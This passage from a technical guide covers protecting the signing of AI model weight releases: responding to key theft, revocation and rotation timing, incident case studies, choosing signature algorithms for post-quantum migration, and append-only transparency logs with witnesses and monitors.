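1. Detect the theft. The managers keep their own list of what they have signed, and a program compares it with every published release record. A signature that nobody remembers making is the clearest alarm.
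2. Stop signing. The operator suspends the publishing program, which would otherwise sign a snapshot for the thief's next record. The timestamp program has to keep running, because without it no server could start after a day. Staff also copy the logs before anyone cleans a machine.
3. Revoke the stolen keys. The root keyholders sign a targets record that leaves them out.
4. Replace them. The same record lists new keys, which the managers have generated on new tokens and different computers. The operator also replaces the snapshot and timestamp keys if the thief could have reached them.
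5. Decide which past releases to keep.
6. Sign those releases again with the new keys.

The last step takes little work, because the managers sign only a few kilobytes of manifest and don't have to move the 140 GB of weights. But they should first compare each manifest with a copy made before the theft. Otherwise, they may use their new keys to sign a manifest that the thief altered or replaced.

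It's better to publish the revocation, the new keys and a newly signed current release together, because revoking first would leave servers with no release they can load after a restart. Spare tokens kept in a safe make this possible within hours. If servers are already loading malicious weights, the operator should publish the revocation at once and accept the downtime.

### Which old signatures survive

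Suppose the theft happened in week 30 and the operator discovered it in week 31. The operator approved 29 releases before the theft and wants an auditor to keep accepting those signatures. The auditor cannot accept every signature dated before week 30, because the thief can write "week 12" in a malicious manifest before signing it. If the date inside the manifest is the only evidence of age, the auditor has to reject everything the stolen keys ever signed.

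A trusted timestamp solves this. An independent service receives the digest of a signature, adds the current time and signs both with its own key. The thief can still forge the operator's signature but can only get a timestamp for the present, so a signature with a timestamp from week 12 must be genuine. An entry in a transparency log also works if outsiders can establish when the log contained it. The timestamp service has to be outside the thief's control, and outside the operator's too if the auditor suspects the operator of backdating.

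The fleet only needs the operator to sign the current release again. This is less useful to the auditor, because a signature made in week 31 shows only that the operator approved those weights in week 31. An operator that expects questions about its past should therefore timestamp every signature at signing, since nobody can honestly add a week 12 timestamp later.

The operator also has to choose the cut-off, which should be the last time it can show that the key was safe. This may be long before the first known misuse. If the operator can't show that the key was ever safe, timestamps give no reason to trust any signature made with it.

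### How long a thief has

The worst-case exposure is the sum of three delays:

*exposure = time to detect + time to publish the revocation + longest time a server accepts old status*

For the example fleet, suppose the operator needs 48 hours to notice the theft and three hours to assemble the root keyholders and publish. The timestamp record lasts 24 hours, so an attacker who controls the storage can keep showing servers the last record from before the revocation for one more day:

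*48 + 3 + 24 = 75 hours*

The third term assumes that the thief doesn't have the timestamp key. With that key, the thief could hide the revocation for up to ten days, and the exposure would rise to about 12 days. With the snapshot key as well, the exposure could last until the old root or targets record expired, up to a year later. This is the practical reason for keeping the timestamp key in a separate cloud account.

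The formula covers only loading a model, so a server that loaded the thief's weights in hour 10 will keep using them unless it checks for revocations while it runs. The example servers should check every hour and unload any release no longer on the approved list. If a running server can't get a fresh timestamp for 24 hours, the operator has to choose between stopping it and letting it run past the limit.

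Rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, even if nobody notices the theft, because the key expires on schedule. Someone who steals a one-year key at a random moment can use it for six months on average, and a 90-day key for 45 days. But an intruder who is still in the signing system can steal the replacement too.

This limit holds only if servers refuse the old key. The sigstore-go flaw described earlier left expired keys usable, and The Hacker News' *GoAhead TLS Flaws Allow Revoked Client Certificates and Enable Session Decryption* (2026) describes a similar flaw in GoAhead, a small web server. Some versions accepted revoked certificates even when the administrator had configured a list of them. After every rotation, the operator can test for such faults by signing a harmless release with a retired key and confirming that a server rejects it.

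### Rollback, freeze and the price of expiry

The version numbers that servers store prevent rollback but not freeze attacks, in which an attacker keeps sending the same genuine but outdated records. The version number never goes down, so the records pass the check and the server never receives news of a release or revocation. The server can detect the attack only if the records have an expiry date.

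Counters have to work for every kind of record. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in the Go implementation of TUF, which checked for rollback incorrectly in every role except the root, so an attacker could make machines install old software with known vulnerabilities. Attackers do use old signed files. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that intruders with administrator access to Central Asian diplomatic networks loaded old boot files. The Windows machines had the security patches but not the revocations, so they still accepted the files.

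Expiry is less popular than counters because somebody has to keep signing new records even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls it "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and describes the threat as fairly narrow. That may be fair for one person's laptop, whose owner might notice that updates have stopped, but a fleet needs expiry to make the third term of the formula finite.

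With a new timestamp record every hour, the tradeoff between exposure and tolerance of outages looks like this:

| Life of the timestamp record | Worst-case exposure | Signing outage that the fleet survives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 57 hours | 5 hours |
| 24 hours | 75 hours | 23 hours |
| 3 days | 123 hours | 71 hours |
| 14 days | 387 hours | 335 hours |

Shortening the record's life from 24 hours to six cuts the exposure by about a quarter, but a fault that begins at midnight could then stop servers from starting before the staff arrive. That risk isn't worth taking while detection takes two days. If the operator could detect a theft in two hours, the total exposure would be 29 hours, 24 of them from the record's life, so a shorter life would make sense.

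### Microsoft, 2023

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated how attackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials. The attackers forged login tokens with a private key that Microsoft used to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it rotated these keys by hand, and it stopped rotating them altogether in 2021 after a large outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm for keys that were too old.

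The stolen Microsoft key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but some enterprise applications accepted it too. Microsoft had published its consumer and enterprise keys through one service without adequately updating the software that distinguished them. The attackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

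The first known access was on May 15, 2023. The State Department noticed it on June 15 in a detailed log it had paid extra for, and Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24. The known misuse therefore lasted 40 days. The logs went back only 30 days, so earlier misuse may have gone undetected. The total exposure is unknown because Microsoft never found out how or when the key was stolen.

The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys or had an alarm for old ones. Microsoft suspects, without firm evidence, that the theft is connected to an intrusion between April and August 2021. If so, retiring the key on schedule in March 2021 would have made it useless before it was stolen.

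The Board recommends rotating keys automatically, for example every month, and keeping logs for at least two years after a key expires. Monthly rotation suits keys that programs use to sign logins. Rotating the example operator's timestamp key monthly would require 12 root signings a year instead of four, which seems too many for a key that can't approve weights. The advice on logs applies to every key in the hierarchy.

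### DigiNotar, 2011

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traces an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, from the web servers on June 17, 2011, to the certificate-issuing servers on July 1. The private keys were in a hardware module, but staff activated them with smartcards, and an active key would sign whatever a compromised server sent it. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10.

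DigiNotar found false certificates on July 19 and revoked 128 of them at once. Fox-IT's *Interim Report* records another 129 revocations on July 21 and 75 more on July 27. By the end of July the company believed it had contained the problem. On August 28, a Gmail user posted a browser warning about a false certificate for Google's sites, and DigiNotar revoked that certificate the next day, 50 days after the first false certificate was issued. (The interim report puts the revocation of a Google certificate on July 29.) An attacker had meanwhile used the false Google certificate to intercept connections from about 298,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran.

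The repeated revocations failed because DigiNotar could revoke only the certificates it knew about. The intruder controlled the servers that held its logs and had tampered with the logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. Some false certificates might have been almost identical to real ones, so nobody could trust any certificate from those servers anymore. On September 1, DigiNotar changed its status service to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones, and by September 20 the company was bankrupt. TUF approves only listed items from the start, since a server rejects any manifest that the release record doesn't list.

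### eMudhra, 2025 to 2026

A signing key can fail without being stolen, as happened in the best-documented case of 2026. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) recounts a report by eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. The company generated 16 keys in hardware modules on April 30, 2025, and used its own script to prepare them for transfer to another maker's modules. One line of the script cut eight of the private keys to a single byte, and staff sent the weak copies for certification because their labels were so similar to the originals'.

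A one-byte key has at most 255 useful values, and anyone could try them all against the public certificate. Reporters recovered all eight keys this way; the smallest was 4. Nobody at the ceremony had compared the certified public keys with the ones first generated, and two audits missed the problem too. Some of eMudhra's signed revocation lists failed their checks in June 2025, which was a warning, but the company cleared the error by signing the lists again with the weak keys.

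An outside researcher reported the keys on October 17, 2026, 535 days after the ceremony. Google received the report at 18:05 UTC and blocked the website certificates in Chrome by 19:45, and Mozilla took just under three hours, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). The public log of website certificates showed none issued under the six website keys before Chrome's block, so browsers that require logging could not have accepted a false one by default. The other two keys were for signing software, which that log doesn't cover.

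Software outside the browsers took longer to protect. Apple blocked the certificates on October 19, but the copy of curl, a download tool, on the same Macs used a separate list of authorities and didn't check for revocation (Jackson, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, 2026). Programs written in Go were protected only after their developers rebuilt them with a new version of Go (The Hacker News, *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns*, 2026). A server in a model fleet may have several such programs, each with its own list of trusted keys, and a revocation has to reach all of them.

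Revocation also disrupted honest users. Jackson warned in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that removing the root would make some servers unreachable for software other than Firefox. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to complaints that two Indian government sites wouldn't load. In November, eMudhra revoked eight more authorities that it had earlier called unaffected. The script had copied their full-strength keys into the memory of an ordinary computer, and the company couldn't show they had been safe. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of misuse but left the global market for website certificates.

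Every rotation includes a ceremony like eMudhra's, so rotating more often creates more chances for such a mistake. The example operator's keyholders should read each new public key from the token that generated it and compare it with the root record before they sign. If signatures start failing after a rotation, the operator should find out why before signing anything again.

Divided into the three terms of the exposure formula, the cases look like this:

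| Case | Until someone noticed | Until the first effective block | Until other software refused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 31 days from first known misuse | 9 days | Up to 3 more days to clear stored logins |
| DigiNotar's Google certificate | 49 days from the first false certificate | 1 day | About 5 more days for most browsers |
| eMudhra | 535 days from the ceremony | 1 hour 40 minutes in Chrome | 2 to 3 days for Apple and Microsoft; longer for some programs |

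Detection took most of the time in all three cases. The 48 hours assumed for the example operator looks optimistic by comparison, although the operator has only one production release a week to check. If detection took 31 days, as in the Microsoft case, the worst-case exposure would be 771 hours instead of 75.

### OpenAI, 2026

OpenAI twice had to replace signing keys for its apps in the spring of 2026. On March 31, a program that it used to sign its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a common software library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably didn't get the signing certificate, but the company treated it as stolen anyway. It began signing with a new certificate and scheduled the old one to be revoked on May 8, 38 days after the exposure.

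Revoking the certificate immediately would have blocked new installations of OpenAI's genuine apps. OpenAI could wait because Apple separately approves Mac apps, a step called notarization, and had agreed to approve nothing new under the old certificate. Macs would therefore block a forged app by default, though a user could override the warning. OpenAI also checked past approvals and found none it didn't expect. A 38-day delay would be reckless for the example operator's release keys, because its publishing program signs automatically and no outside party approves each release.

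In May, malware on two OpenAI employees' devices reached code repositories that contained signing certificates. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced new certificates for the company's Windows, Mac, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI again found no misuse, and it planned to revoke the Mac certificate it had introduced in April on June 12. The two devices didn't yet have the protections chosen after the first incident, which OpenAI was still rolling out.

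## Choosing a signature algorithm that will last

Rotation replaces a key but keeps the algorithm. If someone finds a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, a new key for the same algorithm is as weak as the old one, and a signature made with the old key no longer proves that the new key is genuine. The operator therefore has to change algorithms while the current one is still secure.

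A root key's signature algorithm has to stay secure for as long as any machine trusts the key. In an encrypted session, by contrast, a server signs a message to prove its identity when the connection opens, and someone who breaks the algorithm ten years later can't impersonate the server in that session. Suppose the operator also sells cameras that run a small model, with a root public key fixed in their boot memory until 2036. Anyone who breaks the algorithm before then can sign weights that the cameras will load. In October, NSA (2026), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, called this kind of threat "trust now, exploit later". A December release by NSA (2026) adds that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update once a buyer has the device.

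Long-lived keys also allow more time for slow attacks, which can start as soon as the public key is published. An attack that takes a year per key would finish long after the fleet's 90-day timestamp key had expired, but would leave the attacker up to four years to exploit a five-year root key.

Evidence may have to last even longer. An auditor who checks a 2026 signature in 2036 learns little from it if anyone can forge such signatures by then.

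### Curves, lattices and hashes

The sizes in the table come from RFC 8032 for Ed25519, FIPS 186-5 for ECDSA, FIPS 204 for ML-DSA, FIPS 205 for SLH-DSA, RFC 8554 for LMS and RFC 8391 for XMSS. The approximate numbers of hash calls follow from the same parameters as the sizes. The LMS and XMSS keys shown can each make 1,024 signatures.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Speed | Security rests on | Main operational danger |
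|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | Well under a millisecond to sign or check | A 256-bit elliptic curve | Libraries disagree about some malformed signatures |
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | About the same | A 256-bit elliptic curve | A repeated random number reveals the private key |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | About the same, though signing time varies | Structured lattices | New software and less-studied mathematics |
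| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Somewhat slower than ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | As for ML-DSA-44 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 2.2 million hash calls to sign, 2,100 to check | A hash function | A hardware fault during signing can allow forgeries |
| LMS | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 4,400 hash calls to check | A hash function | Using a one-time key twice allows forgeries |
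| XMSS | 68 bytes | 2,500 bytes | 1,800 hash calls to check | A hash function | As for LMS |

Points on an elliptic curve can be added together. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q = dG*, which is a fixed point *G* added to itself *d* times. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy, but on a 256-bit curve the best published attack using an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 steps to recover *d* from *Q*.

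ECDSA can fail without any such attack. For each signature the signer picks a fresh random number *u*, computes a value *r* from it, and then computes *s = (z + rd)/u*, where *z* is the message's digest and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. If the signer uses the same *u* for two messages, anyone can solve for both secrets:

*u = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂)*

*d = (s₁u − z₁)/r*

Ed25519 avoids this by computing *u* from the private key and the message, so it needs no random numbers when signing.

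ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Forging a signature requires finding an unusually short combination of the grid's vectors. The lattices are structured: they follow an algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster. The signer discards any candidate signature that might leak information about the key, and needs about four attempts on average.

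LMS and XMSS need only a hash function. In LMS, the signer starts with 34 secret values and hashes each one 255 times. The results form a one-time public key. To sign a byte with the value 100, the signer reveals one secret hashed 100 times, and the checker hashes it another 155 times and compares the result. A forger could hash a revealed value further to turn 100 into 101, so two of the 34 values encode a checksum that falls whenever a message byte rises. A Merkle tree combines 1,024 one-time keys under a single digest. The signature contains 34 values and ten tree digests of 32 bytes each, plus 44 bytes of other data.

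If the signer uses a one-time key twice, the two signatures reveal different points on the same hash chains, and a forger can combine them to sign a new message. So the signer must keep a reliable record of which keys it has used. Restoring a signing server from an old backup restores an old record, and the server may then reuse keys. NIST accepts LMS and XMSS only in hardware that never exports the private key, which also rules out ordinary backups.

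SLH-DSA uses similar parts in a tree so large that the signer doesn't need to keep count of its signatures. This makes signatures longer and signing slower. But even when signing takes 2.2 million hash calls, that is only about a thousandth of the work of hashing the 140 GB model.

Signature size matters just as little for the example fleet. An ML-DSA-87 signature and an SLH-DSA-128s signature together take 12.5 kB, or one part in 11 million of a release. But on a device with 64 kB of memory, a single 29,792-byte signature from the strongest small variant of SLH-DSA would fill almost half the memory. A sensor on a link of one kilobit per second would need 37 seconds to receive an ML-DSA-87 signature, compared with half a second for an Ed25519 signature.

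The size difference also affects busy public logs. Storing a key and signature with each of a billion entries takes 96 GB with Ed25519 and 7.2 TB with ML-DSA-87. The example operator can ignore this because it adds about 52 production releases a year.

### What a quantum computer would change

A large quantum computer could recover *d* using Shor's algorithm. Since *Q = dG*, the function *f(a, b) = aG + bQ* equals *(a + bd)G*, so its value stays the same when *a* goes up by *d* and *b* goes down by 1. Shor's algorithm finds this repeating step, which reveals *d*. The work grows only polynomially with the key's length, so a longer key adds little protection. A variant of the algorithm breaks RSA by factoring large numbers.

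Hash functions and HMAC have no such pattern to exploit. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, searches *N* keys in about √*N* steps. A 32-byte HMAC key therefore takes 2^128 steps to find instead of 2^256. The steps have to run one after another, so a hundred machines finish only ten times as fast as one. A 16-byte key, the minimum that Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow, would take only 2^64 steps, which is a good reason to use the full 32 bytes. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA are built on hash functions, so they also keep most of their strength.

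The one lasting advantage of shared-secret schemes is that HMAC outlasts Ed25519, ECDSA and RSA. The advantage is narrow because hash-based signatures outlast them too, without giving 5,000 servers a key that can forge. It also depends on how the secret reached the servers. If the operator sent it over a connection protected by elliptic curves, an attacker who recorded the traffic could decrypt it later and start forging.

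HMAC could still serve as a temporary second check while some servers can't verify post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The operator can add an HMAC tag for each server, using a different secret key for each, and require both the tag and the old signature. Someone who breaks the old signature algorithm would still need a server's key to forge a tag for it.

### The findings of late 2026

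On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal AI model, on the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, the attack's running time grows as *n^O(log n)* when the number of structured components is fixed and *n* is the size of each one. Cryptographers had expected the running time of any attack to grow far faster.

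However, ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and gains strength by adding components, so the attack's advantage at very large *n* doesn't apply. CIRG estimate that breaking even ML-DSA-44 with this attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems that runs on ordinary computers.

CIRG expects the attack to improve, but it is unclear whether it will ever affect the sizes in use. The panel advises continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises current users of ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change is riskier than the attack. On December 3, NIST (2026) said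 it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to speed up their transition.

Other findings, still unpublished, concern cryptography already in wide use. On December 2, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of this cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat." On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had each found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not weaken NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms.

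The best public clue is a list in NSA's guidance of algorithms that operators should search their systems for. As quoted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the list includes EdDSA, the family that Ed25519 belongs to, and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, so it covers P-256. NSA accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for root keys when operators update their systems. Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography library, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

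The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that NSA doesn't call the listed algorithms broken, and that none of them had approval for US national security systems anyway. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, cites an unnamed source who said P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning weaker than expected but not necessarily open to practical attack.

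Experts disagree about what the advisories imply for RSA. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a hint that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. But Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

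There is no official confirmation that Ed25519, P-256 or any other named algorithm has weakened. Even if every rumor of a weakness is false, the example operator should not use a 256-bit curve for a new ten-year root key, because a large quantum computer would break it and the alternatives add a few kilobytes.

### Two signatures of different kinds

Schneier was surprised at first by the advice to switch, because cryptographers have studied the post-quantum algorithms less and AI may find more weaknesses in them. Signing each release with two different algorithms reduces that risk if servers require both signatures, because a forger must then break both algorithms. If servers accept either signature, a forger can attack the weaker algorithm and omit the other signature. The requirement for both therefore belongs in the root record or the server's own image, never in the downloaded release.

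A threshold in TUF doesn't achieve this by itself, because it counts keys regardless of type. If two of three managers must sign and each manager lists one ECDSA key and one ML-DSA key, an attacker who can break ECDSA can forge two signatures and meet the threshold. TUF also lets the operator define a combined key type instead. Each manager's public key then contains one key of each kind, and a signature counts only if both parts are valid.

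The change takes six steps:

1. List every place that stores a public key or checks a signature, including disk images, boot memory and the publishing program.
2. Install software that can check the new algorithm on every server, and confirm that it works.
3. Generate the new keys and have the root keyholders approve them in a new root record, as for any other change of root keys.
4. Sign every release both ways for a few weeks. Servers report failures of the new signature but still load the model.
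5. Require both signatures.
6. When the old algorithm is no longer trustworthy, require only the new one and remove the old public keys everywhere.

Step 6 is easy to leave unfinished. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable trusted key remains. Even a spare server that still holds an old P-256 root therefore needs reinstalling.

The right pair of algorithms depends on what the key is used for. Pairing ML-DSA with P-384 protects against a flaw in ML-DSA, but only until a large quantum computer can break P-384. Pairing ML-DSA with SLH-DSA protects against both dangers. There is also a case for using SLH-DSA alone. If its hash function failed badly enough to allow forgeries, the digests in the manifest would probably be worthless too, and a second signature would not help. Adding another algorithm to SLH-DSA would therefore mainly protect against software bugs.

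For the example fleet, SLH-DSA suits the root keys, which sign only a few records a year. LMS would also work there, because 1,024 signatures are enough and the three-of-five threshold tolerates a lost token. The release managers can use ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA. ML-DSA-87 is the better choice for the timestamp program, which signs about 2,160 records in 90 days. That is too many for the LMS key in the table, and the program runs in a cloud service where somebody might restore an old copy.

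### Renewing old evidence

Signing new releases with a stronger algorithm doesn't protect the old ones. Before the old algorithm is broken, the operator should bundle each old manifest with its signatures, certificates and timestamps, hash the bundle, and have an independent service timestamp the digest using a stronger algorithm. Suppose the operator signs a release with P-256 in 2026 and has the bundle timestamped in 2027, and P-256 is broken in 2031. An auditor in 2036 can check the timestamp, see that the P-256 signature existed by 2027, and accept it as genuine because nobody could have forged it then.

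A transparency log makes renewal easy, since one new signature on the log's current state covers every entry. Replacing a failing hash function takes more work, because the operator has to hash the original weights again with a new function, which is possible only if it has kept them. A year of weekly releases comes to 7.3 TB.

The auditor's reasoning depends on knowing when forgery became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found have always existed, and they are withholding the exact dates they discovered them. Outsiders therefore can't name a date before which every signature made with an affected algorithm was safe. Renewing signatures early takes very little effort and leaves the least doubt.

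### Tools and deadlines

In 2025, the signing tools did not yet fully support post-quantum signatures. Version 1.1.1 of the OpenSSF's model-signing tool accepted bare elliptic-curve keys on P-256, P-384 or P-521. Sigstore's programs generated P-256 keys by default. Sigstore's format had identifiers for ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87, but the developers marked them as experimental and not yet fully functional. An operator with those versions can use P-384 for bare keys and sign the same manifest separately with a post-quantum tool, as long as its servers check both signatures.

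Sigstore's ten-minute certificates give some protection, because someone who later computes a discarded private key would still need a log entry dated within those ten minutes. But the risk then moves to the long-lived keys of the certificate authority and the log, so those keys need stronger algorithms first.

The US government's dates bind its own systems and suppliers, not a private fleet. CNSA 2.0, NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, includes ML-DSA for general use, and LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware, but not SLH-DSA. NSA's original 2022 timetable asked suppliers to support and prefer these algorithms for software and firmware signing by 2025 and to use them exclusively by 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions a further CNSA 2.0 deadline on January 1. According to NSA, all new commercial national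 security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that can't are due to be retired by 2030.

Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order requires civilian agencies to use post-quantum signatures on the most important systems by 2031 and to complete the migration by 2035. Those dates may move because, as Soghoian notes, NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

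## Keeping an append-only log of releases

Suppose someone steals two production managers' keys, signs malicious weights and uploads the release record. The operator's programs automatically add the snapshot and timestamp signatures. The thief copies everything, deletes the record from storage a minute later and sends the copies to 20 of the 5,000 servers. Every signature is valid. When the operator next compares its published records with the managers' own list, they match because the false record is gone. Two dishonest managers could do the same with their own keys.

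A transparency log makes it hard to keep such a release secret. Each server refuses any release without proof that it is in the log, and the operator reads the log. The thief therefore has to log the release, where the operator will see it, before any server will load the weights. Sigsum is a project for logging signed checksums, and the first use it lists is discovering which signatures a given secret key has produced.

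The log doesn't stop someone with a stolen key from signing a release, and it accepts malicious releases as well as good ones. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *RFC 9162*, a specification for logging website certificates, that logs don't prevent false certificates but let the people affected detect them. The log therefore helps only if somebody checks it and nobody can change it afterwards.

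### A tree of eight releases

For each release, the example operator writes one short entry containing the manifest's digest and the managers' signatures. After eight weeks the log has entries *d₁* to *d₈*. The log arranges them in a Merkle tree, the structure that *Sentry* uses for blocks of weights, with two formulas from Laurie and colleagues:

- For a leaf: *Lᵢ = H(0x00 ‖ dᵢ)*
- For a node above two others: *N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)*

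The single digest at the top, *R₈*, is the root.

```
                  R8
             /          \
           E              F
         /   \          /   \
       A       B      C       D
      / \     / \    / \     / \
     L1 L2   L3 L4  L5 L6   L7 L8
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from nodes. Without them, node *A* would be the plain hash of the 64 bytes formed by joining *L₁* and *L₂*, and someone could claim that those bytes were an entry. A list of four such false entries would have the same root as the real list of eight.

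If anyone later changes release 3, *L₃* changes, and so do *B*, *E* and the root. The 32-byte root therefore fixes the content and order of all eight entries.

To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator sends a server three digests: *L₄*, *A* and *F*. The server then does the following:

1. It hashes the entry for release 3 to get *L₃ = H(0x00 ‖ d₃)*.
2. It computes *B = H(0x01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)*.
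3. It computes *E = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B)*.
4. It computes *H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F)* and compares the result with the root *R₈*, which the log has signed.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To forge one for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find different inputs that hash to the same root, which collision resistance makes infeasible.

A consistency proof shows that the log only grew. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. A tree whose size isn't a power of two splits at the largest power of two below its size, so the first four entries sit under *E* and the other two under *C*. The old root was *R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C)*. The log now sends *C*, *D* and *E*, again three digests, and the auditor computes two roots from them:

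*R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C)*

*R₈ = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D))*

If the first result matches the saved root and the second matches the new one, the auditor can tell without seeing any entries that the first six are the same in both trees, because *E* and *C* fix them.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries and adds one digest to an inclusion proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) digests. With 32-byte digests, a proof for a million entries has 20 digests and takes 640 bytes, while a proof for a billion takes 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more digest. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) explains that short proofs matter because they let clients check an operator that might want to omit entries or remove them later. The example operator adds 52 entries a year, so its proofs after the first year have at most six digests.

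### Signed states, split views and witnesses

All of this depends on the server having the right root. The log regularly signs a short statement of its name, number of entries and root. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for such logs, has an example in which three lines of text describe a log of 20,852,163 entries.

A dishonest log can sign two such states. If the thief also controls the log's key, they can build one tree with the genuine release 8 and another with malicious weights in eighth place, then show the false tree to the 20 servers and the genuine one to everybody else. In this attack, called a split view, both sets of proofs are correct, each for its own root. Laurie and colleagues leave split views outside their specification, and say users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

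Two signed states with the same size and different roots are proof of cheating, since an honest log never signs both. But a server in one building and an auditor in another would have to compare what they received. Witnesses make the comparison for them. A witness is an independent party that remembers the latest state it has seen of a log and signs a new one only if it extends the old one. According to the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the exchange goes like this:

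1. The log sends the witness its new signed state, the size of the last state that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between them.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the old size with its own record.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the size hasn't changed, the root must be identical.
4. It saves the new state, then returns its own signature with the current time.

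The witness has to compare the states and save the new one in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could sign a larger state and then a smaller one. It stores only one state for each log, which keeps the work light enough for volunteers.

A server then accepts a root only with signatures from enough witnesses. If there are *n* witnesses, each server requires *q* signatures and each monitor requires *m*, then at least *q + m − n* witnesses must have signed both the server's state and the monitor's, so a split view requires at least that many dishonest witnesses. With three witnesses and two signatures required on each side, one dishonest witness is enough. If monitors require all three signatures, it takes two. Monitors can require more signatures than servers because they can wait when a witness is down, whereas a server that needs to start can't.

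Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* applies the same arithmetic to ten witnesses. If servers accept signatures from any three, monitors need regular signatures from at least eight. The witness protocol doesn't specify how monitors should get these extra signatures.

A witness doesn't read the log's entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness couldn't tell whether the logged firmware was legitimate. It also describes 15 small hardware witnesses placed with trusted custodians around the world. One Google team, TrustFabric, operates all 15, so they count as a single party for reputation. The example operator should therefore count organizations, not devices, when it sets *q*.

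### Monitors

A monitor reads every entry and looks for ones that shouldn't be there. The example operator's monitor could run every ten minutes on a machine outside the release system. It would download the new entries, recompute the root from the full list, compare that with the witnessed state, and check each entry against the managers' own list. It should also check the time on the witnesses' signatures. Valsorda's first version lacked this check, so whoever ran the log could have hidden new entries from a monitor by serving it an old state.

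This shortens the slowest part of the response to a theft. If a monitor and a person on call need one hour to notice a stolen key, instead of the 48 assumed earlier, the worst case falls from 75 hours to 28.

The operator can also have servers refuse any release until 28 hours after a witness first signed a log state containing it. By then, the operator has revoked the stolen keys and every timestamp record from before the revocation has expired. The waiting period would therefore prevent a thief without the timestamp key from ever getting the weights loaded, whereas the log alone would only detect the release. Urgent fixes also have to wait 28 hours, unless the managers use the emergency exception described earlier. The operator should log those exceptions too.

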